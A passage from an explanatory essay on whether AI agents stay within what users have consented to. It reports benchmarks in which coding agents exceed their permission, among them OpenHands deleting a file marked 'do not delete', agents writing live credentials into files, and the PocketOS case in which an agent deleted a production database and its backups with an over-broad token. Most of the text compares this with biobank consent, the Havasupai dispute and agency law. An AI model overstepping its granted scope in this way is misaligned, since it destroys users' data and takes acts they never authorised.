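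The researchers then wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether a block of text told the agent what the user's consent covered. When Claude Code ran on the model GLM-4.6, it overstepped in 0.0% of the scenarios with this statement and 17.1% without it. Without the statement, the rate rose from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

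Removing the statement gives the agent less evidence of the limit, but it doesn't enlarge the user's permission. Somebody who asks for a tidy folder hasn't agreed to lose the passwords to a live system, whether or not they mention them. The agents in this test were therefore much better at following a limit they could read than at working out one that a sensible colleague would have assumed. This is a problem for researchers, because a benchmark that spells out the limits will make agents look safer than they are with ordinary requests. It is a bigger problem for Ana, whose two sentences state no limits.

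The size of the effect is less certain than the jump from zero suggests. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound for a sensitive group of cases. In their larger set of 500 scenarios, the statement of scope varied together with four other features, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios in this set with no stated limit and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference that could be due to chance.

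That second figure is still worrying, because the agent went too far in more than a tenth of the scenarios where it was given a limit. In one of them, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, was running GLM-4.6 when it deleted a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the company had to keep for legal compliance. Stating a limit seems to help in at least some cases, but an agent may still ignore it.

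### The same model in different software

The software around a model can greatly change how often it oversteps. In the set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, 10.4% inside Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% inside OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1.1% inside OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in policy, with OpenHands tending to stop and ask before continuing while the other three go ahead.

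That explanation is incomplete. The experiment ran with interactive confirmation switched off, including in OpenHands, so approval prompts can't account for the gap. The cause might be the instructions OpenHands gives the model or the way it ends a turn, but the experiment didn't test these separately. The automatic scoring rules also raised some false alarms. They had flagged 25 of the 50 runs that human reviewers rechecked, and the reviewers judged six of those 25 acceptable.

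The same seven researchers soon ran a second study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They tested four coding agents with five models each, 500 times per combination, and recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. In one task, the user asked only for an old database to be moved to a new format, but all four agents wrote the live system's connection details into a file when they could have referred to them by name. Rates of overeager behaviour ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across the combinations. OpenHands, the most restrained agent in the first study, had the highest average in this one, at 36% against 11% to 16% for the others.

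The two studies used different scoring. The second counted any file that an agent added or deleted without being asked, even one the user might have been glad to have. Some of the models were also different versions. These two papers are not enough to call OpenHands either safe or unsafe.

SNARE's overall rate is almost the same as AuthorizationBench's, but this is probably a coincidence. SNARE is designed to provoke oversteps. It gives more of its runs to the kinds of scenario in which an agent has already overstepped, and it adds pressure, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes. SNARE therefore calls its figure an elicitation rate and warns that it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. SNARE also sometimes adds "Feel free to clean up anything else" to the request while leaving the forbidden acts unchanged. A user who wrote that would have widened the permission,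 so some of the acts counted as oversteps might have been allowed.

In SNARE, the framework accounted for 56% of the variation that the statistical analysis explained, and the model for 21%. In AuthorizationBench, rates of overstepping varied more between models than between frameworks. Its four models averaged between 15.4% and 23.7%, and its three frameworks between 18.1% and 19.7%. It tested different frameworks from SNARE, and most of its tasks had nothing to do with programming. A model's rate in one product may still be a poor predictor of its rate in another. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in 13.5% of AuthorizationBench runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

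### How small chances add up

A standing permission gives an agent a new chance to go too far with every act, while approval of one task gives it only one. If each act has the same probability *p* of overstepping, independent of the others, the chance that all *n* acts stay within bounds is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one overstep is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose Ana's assistant performs 20 acts a day. The probabilities per act below are only illustrations.

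| Chance of overstepping per act | After a day (20 acts) | After a week (140) | After 30 days (600) | After a year (7,300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 76% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 13% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 52% |

An assistant that oversteps once in a thousand actions would seem very reliable to anyone who tried it for an afternoon. Over a year, Ana should expect it to overstep about seven times, though many of these might be as trivial as Emily's lost promotions.

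The 19.2% figure is not a suitable value for *p* in this formula, because it describes whole tasks, each of which may involve many acts, and because the researchers deliberately chose tempting tasks.

Oversteps also don't seem to be independent across runs of the same task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and framework. If each run had had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, about 47% of these sets of three would have contained at least one, but only 24.3% did. A given agent seems to overstep repeatedly on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

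The variety of the work therefore matters. If Ana's assistant only repeats the same vegetable order, the formula overstates her risk, and any problem will probably appear in the first few weeks. A permission to "keep me healthy" keeps leading to new kinds of task, each of which the assistant might handle badly. The formula works reasonably well for a varied stream of unrelated tasks if *p* is an average.

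None of the benchmarks tested a long-standing permission. AuthorizationBench stopped each run after 35 turns or about five minutes, and SNARE after ten minutes. These runs were too short to show whether an agent would treat last month's unchallenged act as a precedent for this month's. If agents do, the risk over a year could be higher than the formula gives, though it could be lower if users notice and correct mistakes.

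### One overstep at PocketOS

The formula counts oversteps but doesn't measure how much damage one can do, which depends largely on the agent's access. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

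The agent's task involved a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. Techzine reports that the agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by itself, using a token meant for a limited function. In a post reproduced by Readwise, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the company had created the token for routine work on internet domains and would never have stored it had it known that the token could also delete live data.

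The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* explains that even Railway's most restricted type of token let its holder do anything within one environment, so a token meant for changing a website's address settings could also delete the storage. Railway didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion, and it kept the storage volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

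PocketOS had given the agent permission for a task in the test system, but the token gave access to everything in the live one. The agent's guess caused the deletion, but the same guess would have been harmless with a narrower token. Techzine also observes that putting safety rules in the agent's instructions did not enforce them. Much of the coverage focused on the agent's written "confession" that it had broken those rules. The model wrote it after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

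Early reports overstated the loss. Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and Techzine said that the company couldn't fully recover the data from recent months. Days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also says Railway helped recover it.

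The data seems to have come from disaster backups that Railway kept elsewhere. A Railway customer, docrocket-mad, cites a company blog post of 29 April for this in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, and asks for the same help with their own lost database. Railway also extended a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware.

The lasting loss was therefore probably small, but rental companies spent hours reconstructing bookings by hand, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect a car. PocketOS avoided a worse loss because the agent's token couldn't reach one set of copies.

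### Can users draw the line in advance?

It is up to companies such as Railway to offer narrower tokens. Users can take a simpler step and write down what an agent may do before they start it. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. The study was motivated in part by a case in which an agent kept deleting a researcher's emails after she had told it to stop.

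The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to taking an airport trip. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond them:

- calling the airport to confirm a flight
- adding travel insurance for $12
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading the user's bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
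- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading the user's private messages

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven oversteps, to the participant. The third group first wrote standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

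| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Oversteps approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest oversteps. The difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model-review group did not. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, which could have distorted the result, but the original random sample shows the same pattern. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them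 was included, though that setup time would matter less over weeks of use.

The rules offered little protection because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

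It isn't clear why these participants said yes so often. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the approval figures, but that can't fully explain it, because the group let through 60% of all its oversteps. Writing rules might have made people feel they had already dealt with the dangers, but the experiment didn't test that, and participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

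Those 133 actions were arguably not oversteps. If Ana's assistant asks whether to buy a lounge pass and she says yes, she has permitted the purchase, even if it has nothing to do with her original request. Yan accepts that the approvals didn't break the participants' rules and counts the actions as overreach only because the assigned tasks didn't call for them. But the approvals are weaker evidence of permission if people didn't mean them. Before the simulated day began, participants had said what they would want in similar situations, and nearly half of the rule-writing group later approved at least one action of a kind to which they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have been clicking through. The purchases and messages were also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake.

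A firmer rule would have needed reliable software to apply it. In the experiment, actions were categorised by hand, but Yan also built a system in which an AI model reads a tool's description and decides which rules apply. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but also led to more unnecessary prompts.

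People also had good reasons to avoid "never". Most of the categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions, and the few "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 11 actions that their tasks required. Private information was an exception, because every attempt to read it was an overstep. "Never" would have stopped all of those attempts without blocking any wanted actions, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known that "never" was safe there unless someone had told them in advance what the assistant would try to do.

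## Can people consent to uses that nobody can yet describe?

The people who wrote rules for Yan's simulated assistant had to decide about actions they hadn't seen. Medical researchers have asked donors to do much the same for decades. A biobank is an organised collection of human samples, such as blood or tissue, usually kept with information about the donors' health. Donors consent when they give a sample, but the bank may store it for decades and supply it to dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Most of those projects haven't been designed when the donor signs.

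In ordinary medical research, consent is specific. Someone who joins a study of treadmill exercise hears about the risk of injury, or of pain if the researchers take a muscle sample, and agrees to that study only. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) explain in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* why specific consent is hard to use in a biobank. Asking every donor for new consent before every study takes money and time away from research, and if some donors don't agree again, the remaining samples may no longer represent the whole group.

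Most biobanks therefore use some version of broad consent, in which the donor agrees once to a class of future uses, such as cancer research, within stated limits and under continuing oversight. Blanket consent covers any future research. Klingstrom, Bongcam-Rudloff and Reichel (2017) note in *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* that some writers use "broad" for what others call blanket consent, so people who seem to disagree about broad consent may have different arrangements in mind.

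### The Havasupai blood samples

A well-known dispute over stored samples involves the Havasupai, a Native American tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. Martin turned to Therese Markow, an ASU geneticist, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested in that, though he didn't rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which drew mostly on an investigation by a lawyer, Stephen Hart. At that stage of the case, the court had to view the evidence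 in the light most favourable to the tribe.

Researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people in the early 1990s. Other scientists had recently linked a gene variant to the high rate of diabetes among the Pima, another Native American people, but the Havasupai did not have that variant. In November 1991 Markow reported that members of the tribe were too alike genetically for her to conclude that genes explained the disease.

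The blood stayed in a university freezer, and researchers went on using it. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) cites a count of 23 papers, articles and dissertations that used the samples. Fifteen of them were about schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration rather than diabetes. The migration studies addressed the theory that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Asia, while Havasupai tradition holds that the people originated in the canyon. Markow also sent samples to researchers at other universities and to a commercial laboratory, although the consent form had described research at ASU.

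The tribe learned of this in 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student who had given blood years earlier, to a doctoral presentation. She asked the presenter whether he had permission to use Havasupai blood. Within months the tribe banished the university's employees from its reservation, and in 2004 the tribe and a group of its members sued.

The members' objections were about much more than privacy. In a New York Times report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010), one elder says the migration research hurts the people who have been telling the tribe's origin stories to their grandchildren. The vice chairman says the tribe's sovereign rights rest on its having come from the canyon, and some members feared the research could threaten their claim to the land. A woman who had recruited donors felt she had let her people down. Lawyers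 for the individual members also wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the health clinic.

The case ended in April 2010, when the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and to return the blood. The board had spent $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits. The joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) also records a formal apology, scholarships and plans to seek money for a clinic and a high school.

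No court decided which studies the donors had agreed to. In 2005 a federal judge dismissed the informed consent claim, reasoning that the members knew they were having blood drawn, so their consent was effective even if somebody had misled them about the research. That reasoning treats the blood draw as the only thing that required permission, though nearly all the harm the members described came later. The state appeals court revived the case in 2008, but on a procedural question about how people must notify public bodies before suing them. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) notes that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to store samples for future and possibly unrelated studies.

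### What the donors had agreed to

Both sides could cite the consent form, which about 100 people signed. It was headed "Medical Genetics at Havasupai" and gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Markow argued that this wording left her free to study any disease or behavioural health problem in the tribe. She said she had kept the form simple because English was a second language for many donors. The Arizona Board of Regents' *Joint Answering Brief* (2008) also quotes a script for recruiting donors, which gives diabetes, schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases.

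The tribe could answer that almost everyone who explained the project had described it as a study of diabetes. Martin had repeatedly told the Tribal Council this. Kevin Zuerlein, who collected the first samples, told Hart that he had mentioned the other illnesses but had presented diabetes as the purpose. Daniel Benyshek, who took over in 1991, described only diabetes. He noticed that people hesitated to sign documents, so he asked for spoken consent. Markow maintained that Benyshek had collected written forms and that they must have been lost when she moved to another university.

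So different donors may have given different permissions. Someone who only heard Benyshek's explanation agreed to much less than the form described. Under Dougherty's evidential account, the conversations and the letters to the council count as well as the form, so schizophrenia research seems to fall outside what most donors permitted, although the form's wording alone covers it. The migration studies are hard to justify on either reading, because migration from Asia isn't a disorder. The inbreeding research is a less clear case, because inbreeding can make people more susceptible to disease.

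In its banishment order, the tribe objected to research "unrelated to diabetes or any other medical disorder", which is a narrower complaint than objecting to all research on anything but diabetes. The Tribal Council also had some notice of the other research six years before the dispute. In 1997 Martin wrote to the council that one of Markow's students had examined genes that scientists study partly for their role in schizophrenia, and that a grant for this work had helped to pay for the blood sampling. But Martin added that Markow had gone no further with those genes because the Havasupai had said they weren't interested in more behavioural research, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they had already agreed to such research.

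People still argued about the case after the settlement. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* responds to the science writer Ricki Lewis, who had spoken to Markow and concluded that the alleged wrongs never happened. The Center objects that Lewis doesn't seem to have spoken to any member of the tribe.

According to Drabiak-Syed, the first Havasupai project the university's ethics board approved was Markow's study of schizophrenia, and by then her team had been collecting blood for a whole summer. The application the board assessed didn't match what people in the village were hearing. Ethics review protects donors' choices only if the reviewers know what those choices were.

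The arrangement also lacked most of what defenders of broad consent ask for. Teaching slides from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, divide broad consent into an initial agreement, a process for approving later studies and, wherever feasible, continuing communication with donors. The Havasupai had a vague initial agreement and one letter. Hank Greely, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*, makes the same point by calling consent a process and not a form. So the case is much stronger evidence against seeking broad permission with a broadly worded form and a narrow spoken explanation than against broad consent itself, which it doesn't refute.

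### Can broad consent be informed?

The main philosophical defence of broad consent is that people can make an informed decision without knowing everything that will result. A man who lets a friend choose a film doesn't know what he will see, but he knows who is choosing, roughly how long the film will last and that he can walk out. Similarly, a donor can know who runs a biobank, what kind of research it supports, who approves each project and how to withdraw. Bioethicists including Helgesson and Sheehan defend broad consent, and one of Sheehan's articles is titled *Broad consent is informed consent*.

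Mikkelsen and colleagues add that a donor who understands how the bank works understands most of the risk. The physical danger is almost over once the blood is drawn. The remaining risk is mainly that somebody leaks, steals or misuses personal information, which depends much more on the bank's security and sharing policies than on whether a given project studies the heart or the lungs. A single conversation at the start can also give the donor time for questions and let a member of staff check whether the donor has understood.

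They go further and suggest that specific consent would probably inform donors badly, because each request would focus on a study rather than the bank. That doesn't seem to follow, since a bank could explain its security when people join and still describe each new study later. The real obstacle is the burden of asking again, which is a good practical reason for broad consent but doesn't make it more informative.

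Hansson and colleagues argued in 2006 that allowing broad consent respects autonomy. If a competent adult wants to support research in general and doesn't want to hear about every project, a rule that forbids broad consent overrides that wish. Budimir, Polašek and colleagues (2011), in *Ethical aspects of human biobanks*, reviewed 154 publications and found that Hansson's article had the most citations per year. Most of the authors they reviewed thought broad consent was the most workable option for studies not yet planned, provided that the research was important, the bank protected privacy as far as possible, donors could withdraw and an ethics board approved every study. This agreement is among academics, though, and most of the literature came from a few wealthy countries. Only 34 of the publications investigated what other people thought.

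Critics reply that consent requires the information that is missing. Hofmann asked in the title of a 2009 article whether broadening consent also meant diluting ethics. On this view, a biobank's form tells donors how their blood will be stored and who will oversee its use, but not what research it will be used for. Calling their agreement "informed consent" therefore lets researchers claim the moral authority of informed consent without meeting its conditions.

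Defenders of broad consent can answer that every consent leaves something out. Manson's patient didn't need to know that the syringe came from Scotland, and a donor doesn't need to know which brand of machine reads her DNA. But this answer works only if the unknown use is a detail like the syringe's origin, and that depends on what a donor has a right to control. The migration studies physically harmed nobody, and the distress they caused didn't depend on a stranger learning any donor's name. If donors' only remaining interest is privacy, the subject of a study is a detail, but if they also have a claim over what researchers try to establish about them from their blood, what they said when they consented must separately support studying that subject. Much of the dispute that seems to be about information is about whether donors have this claim.

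Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that donors have such an interest and that broad consent protects it poorly. They imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in one branch of the field. The bank has a record of her agreement but not of her reasons, so it supplies her sample. Her values may also change over the years, and both problems can arise even if everyone acts in good faith.

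The best reply is to ask the donor to accept this risk openly. She can agree because she thinks the research as a whole is worth it, even though she knows the bank may support some studies she would have refused. That is a real choice, and anyone who finds the risk unacceptable can decline. The reply is less convincing when she doesn't know which objectionable uses are possible. The Havasupai donors might well have accepted "a small chance of a study you dislike" without imagining a study of where their ancestors came from.

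One donor also cannot accept the risk for others. A study of one Havasupai person's DNA is partly a study of her cousins, who may not have agreed to it. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that a collection that keeps a group's name can stigmatize the group even after researchers remove individuals' names.

### What donors accept

Tomlinson and colleagues tested how general agreement differs from agreement to particular uses in a survey of about 1,600 US adults, published in JAMA in 2015. Roughly two-thirds were willing to donate to a biobank under blanket consent. Willingness fell when the researchers named particular ways scientists might use the samples. Only about half were still willing when the example was research on safer and more effective abortion methods.

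Most people who agreed in general still agreed when given a controversial example, which supports the claim that many donors mean what they sign. But a substantial minority agreed to any use and then objected to a specific one. Under blanket consent, a bank could use their samples for that purpose and cite their signatures as permission. The survey asked about imaginary donations, and naming abortion may have made it seem a more likely use than it would be in a real bank, so the size of the drop probably matters less than the fact that there was one.

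Donors worry about misuse, but Klingstrom and colleagues report that people in interview studies also want researchers to use their samples efficiently and want access to the resulting information. Academic and public debate has concentrated on privacy and control, but a biobank also lets its donors down if it leaves thousands of samples unused because an old consent form is too narrow.

### Ways of asking again

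Several arrangements are meant to give donors more control than broad consent does, without requiring staff to visit each donor. Kaye and colleagues propose dynamic consent, in which donors use an online platform to follow the bank's work, receive requests and change their choices. Tiered consent lets donors choose categories when they join, such as cancer research but not commercial research. Ploug and Holm advocate meta consent, which lets donors choose how the bank should ask for their consent to different kinds of research. For example, a donor might agree once to all publicly funded health research but want a separate request for any study with military applications.

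| Arrangement | What the donor decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Whether to join each study | Constant requests, and gaps in the data when donors don't agree again |
| Dynamic consent | Whatever the platform asks, with choices open to change | The costs of whichever kind of consent it delivers, and less privacy from family pressure |
| Tiered consent | Which categories of research may use the sample | Categories overlap and change |
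| Meta consent | How the bank should ask about each category | The same, and donors must design their own scheme |
| Broad consent | Whether to accept one class of uses and its oversight | Studies that some donors would have refused |
| "Deep" broad consent | The same, with stated values, exclusions and regular news | Rigid limits, and news that donors may not read |

Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that dynamic consent is mainly a way of delivering requests. Donors who are asked about each study through the platform still give specific consent, though it is cheaper to collect, while those who are asked only once give broad consent online. Mikkelsen and colleagues also worry about donors answering at home. A nurse can make sure that a patient decides in private and without being rushed, but nobody can tell whether a relative is looking over a donor's shoulder at home. This concern seems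 fair for decisions about genetic disease in a family, but rather exaggerated for a request to reuse a blood sample in a vitamin study.

Asking donors to consent by category creates a different problem, because the categories can overlap. A donor may accept public research and refuse private research, but many university projects have commercial partners, and some share patent rights with them. The bank must then either exclude every borderline study or have its staff classify each one, which leaves staff making a choice that appears to be the donor's. The cloning example is also a problem for tiered consent, because a tick beside "cancer research" shows which category the donor chose but not why.

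A more basic objection to repeated requests is that people stop considering them. Mikkelsen and colleagues warn that some donors may tire of the requests and leave, and that others may agree out of habit, but they don't measure either effect. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest the worry is justified, although a coding session with dozens of prompts is a harsher test than a few messages a year from a biobank. A request is useful only if the person is likely to think about it, so a biobank that asks more often may learn less from each answer.

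Boers and colleagues instead describe broad consent as consent to governance. Donors can't assess future studies, so they should assess the people and procedures that will review them. Klingstrom and colleagues list one version in which donors transfer their decisions to a trustee independent of the biobank. They also doubt that any form of consent removes the need for someone to judge what it covers. Research changes gradually, so even under specific consent somebody must decide when a project has changed enough to count as a new one.

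Mikkelsen and colleagues propose "deep" broad consent, which adds two duties to governance of this kind. First, before each study, reviewers must ask whether it falls within what the donors agreed to, separately from whether it is otherwise ethical. So that reviewers can judge this, the consent form must name the bank's core values and any excluded research. Second, the bank must regularly send all donors news, perhaps once a year, about completed and newly approved studies. The consent form would include this second duty, so that consent remains valid only as long as the bank keeps donors informed.

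Both duties would have helped the Havasupai. A reviewer who compared a migration study with the stated purpose would have had an obvious reason to stop it, and annual letters would have raised the matter long before 2003. But the reviewer would also have needed to know what Benyshek was telling people aloud. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, found that some guidelines simply recommend broad consent for "future research". Researchers could then interpret for themselves which later uses that covers, and a reviewer checking proposed uses against such wording would approve nearly all of them.

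Mikkelsen and colleagues concede that the proposal's firm limits will rule out some studies that donors would have accepted if asked individually, and that reviewers will sometimes misjudge what a minority of donors would object to. The news also protects only people who read it. Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that donors are free to ignore it, which is true, but a donor who ignores it has only the protection of ordinary broad consent and a committee.

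Others would change the relationship between donors and researchers. Caplan and Moreno, in *Havasu 'Baaja informed consent*, ask why researchers shouldn't invite people to make a gift to science, which would avoid the difficulties of informed consent. But people often give things for a reason, and the Havasupai gave blood because they wanted help with diabetes. A Canadian geneticist who works with aboriginal communities has suggested instead that donors lend their DNA for a particular study and then take the sample back. A loan gives up most of the advantage of a biobank, but it suits a community that has good reason to distrust one.

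### What the rules permit

The recitals of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) describe both specific and broad consent. Under Recital 32, consent to the use of personal data should be specific and should cover every purpose. Under Recital 33, people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the work meets recognised ethical standards, because researchers often can't fully identify their purposes when they collect data. People should also be able to consent to only some areas or parts of a project. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 33 concerns scientific research, so a company can't rely on it to get open-ended consent for an ordinary consumer service.

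The United States added an explicit option for broad consent when it revised the Common Rule, its regulations for federally funded research on people. Since 2019, researchers have been able to ask once to store identifiable samples or data and use them in later studies. They must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow. Unless they plan to tell donors about each study, they must also warn donors that they won't be told the details and might have refused some of the studies. When researchers rely on the matching exemption from full review, an ethics board must still confirm that the new study fits the original consent.

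The Declaration of Taipei, which the World Medical Association adopted in its current form in 2016, sets ethical standards for health databases and biobanks. It allows donors to consent to multiple and indefinite uses, but only if they have been told about things such as the purpose, the risks, who will have access, how the bank is governed and protects privacy, and whether anyone may profit. An independent ethics committee must approve the bank and check whether the original consent is sufficient for each planned use.

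A signature agreeing to "any future use" is not enough under any of these rules. But the US rules leave a large gap, because work on samples that researchers can't link to a person generally doesn't count as research on people. A scientist who receives Havasupai blood labeled with the tribe's name but not the donors' names might therefore need no consent, even though the tribe's label is what made the migration studies hurtful.

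### How far the comparison reaches an AI assistant

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that AI has opened a "consent gap". People can agree to let a company train a system on their data, but they can't meaningfully agree to everything the system might later produce from it. They call this the scope problem. In one of their examples, a voice actor lets a company use recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model could imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. They also describe a problem about time, because a trained model keeps the influence of a person's data and the person can't easily withdraw that influence.

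The actor's position resembles that of a biobank donor. Both give something once, other people decide how to use it, and the results may appear years later without their knowledge. The actor can't foresee every sentence the voice will be used to say, just as a donor can't foresee every experiment. But some of what Pistilli and Trevelin call impossible depends on the terms of the permission. A contract that limits the voice to audiobooks and lets someone enforce the limit would exclude the political endorsement without listing it, so the actor needs that limit more than a complete description of future uses.

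Ana's situation differs from the actor's because her assistant works for her and talks to her every day, so it can ask about one dinner in a few seconds. The strongest practical argument for broad consent in a biobank, that researchers can't keep tracking down thousands of people, therefore mostly doesn't apply. Her attention is still limited, and too many questions could lead her to approve things out of fatigue or habit, which is a reason to choose the questions carefully rather than ask none. The assistant can also record why she wants something. If Ana says she avoids late meals only because of her sleep, it has the kind of information that the bank lacked about the woman who objected to cloning.

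In most other respects, Ana's permission has weaker support than a donor's. People dispute exactly what counts as "cancer research", but a committee can say with confidence that a study of ancient migration doesn't. "Keep me healthy" excludes so little that it is closer to blanket consent than to broad consent. Ana could narrow it by excluding, for example, her friendships and her medical correspondence, just as Mikkelsen and colleagues want a bank to list research it won't support.

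No one reviews the assistant's plans on her behalf, either. In research, an ethics committee from outside the team reads a proposal before the work begins and can ask whether it fits what the donors agreed to. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks for dangerous actions, and declining a concert isn't one. The classifier also comes from the company that sells the agent, whereas the Declaration of Taipei requires an independent committee.

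The most important difference between a biobank and an assistant is risk. Stored blood can't do anything further to the donor's body, so Mikkelsen and colleagues can argue that the danger depends on how the biobank is run and hardly at all on the individual study. An assistant's acts vary enormously in risk, even when they serve the same purpose. Ordering spinach, sending a test result to a clinic and telling Ana to stop taking a medicine are all ways of keeping her healthy, but she learns very little about the danger of each from knowing that a reputable company runs the assistant. So even if broad consent is good enough for a biobank, that doesn't show it is good enough for an assistant that can act on a person's body, money and relationships.

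Pistilli and Trevelin describe another danger, which they call the autonomy trap. Someone who agrees to the use of her data may help build a system that later narrows her options, as when a lender uses her financial history to refuse her credit. The permission Ana gives could do the same. If the assistant declines invitations for six months, her friends may stop inviting her, and her quiet evenings will then look like evidence that she prefers them. Biobank studies rarely change a donor in ways that make her original consent seem to cover more.

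Regular updates would help Ana more than they help most donors, because she can still correct what the assistant does next. They would have to be selective, because at 20 acts a day a complete weekly account would have 140 entries, and she would probably skim it, as people skim permission prompts. A useful account would leave out routine matters such as the spinach and begin with any new kind of act, such as the assistant's first message to her doctor.

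The assistant's makers could also face a dispute like the Havasupai case. Suppose Ana accepted terms that allow "wellness services", but the setup screen mentioned only groceries and dental appointments. If the assistant then shared her sleep data with an insurer, the company could cite the terms, as Markow cited the form, but Ana could point to everything the company had shown her before she agreed.

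## Does an AI agent stop when its permission is withdrawn?

If Ana found out that her assistant was sharing her sleep data with an insurer, she would probably tell it to stop before she argued about the terms. Withdrawing permission affects only future actions, so to prevent an action it has to take effect before the commit point, the last moment at which the action can still be stopped. If the assistant has already sent the data, telling it to stop can only prevent later transfers.

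### The rule for human agents

In US law, according to the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent, whatever the two of them agreed beforehand. A shop owner who has promised to keep a buying agent for a year can still end the agent's authority before the year is up, although she may owe compensation. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If the agent signs a contract in the morning and the owner's message arrives that afternoon, the agent still has authority at the time of signing.

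Authority can also lapse without a message, when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, if a human assistant was declining Ana's invitations because she was ill in January, the assistant would no longer have authority to decline them for that reason in June.

Other people may need notice too. Suppose Ana's grocer has filled her assistant's orders every week for a year, and she revokes the assistant's authority without telling the grocer. As long as the grocer can reasonably believe that she still authorizes the orders, the assistant keeps what lawyers call apparent authority, and Ana may have to pay for them. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) similarly provides that revocation ends an agency for every person who has notice of it.

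The main exception is a power held as security. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell her shares if she doesn't repay a loan. This power protects the lender, and it would be worthless if the borrower could cancel it when she stopped paying. So unless they agreed otherwise, the power survives her attempt to revoke it, and even her loss of mental capacity, until she repays the loan. Ana's assistant is supposed to work for her benefit and holds nothing as security, so its makers couldn't use this exception to keep it running.

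It is fairly simple to tell an employee who answers the phone that their permission has been withdrawn. The same message to an AI agent may first reach a company's server, then the program that runs the agent, and only later the text that the model takes in. The agent can take many actions during that delay.

### Summer Yue's inbox

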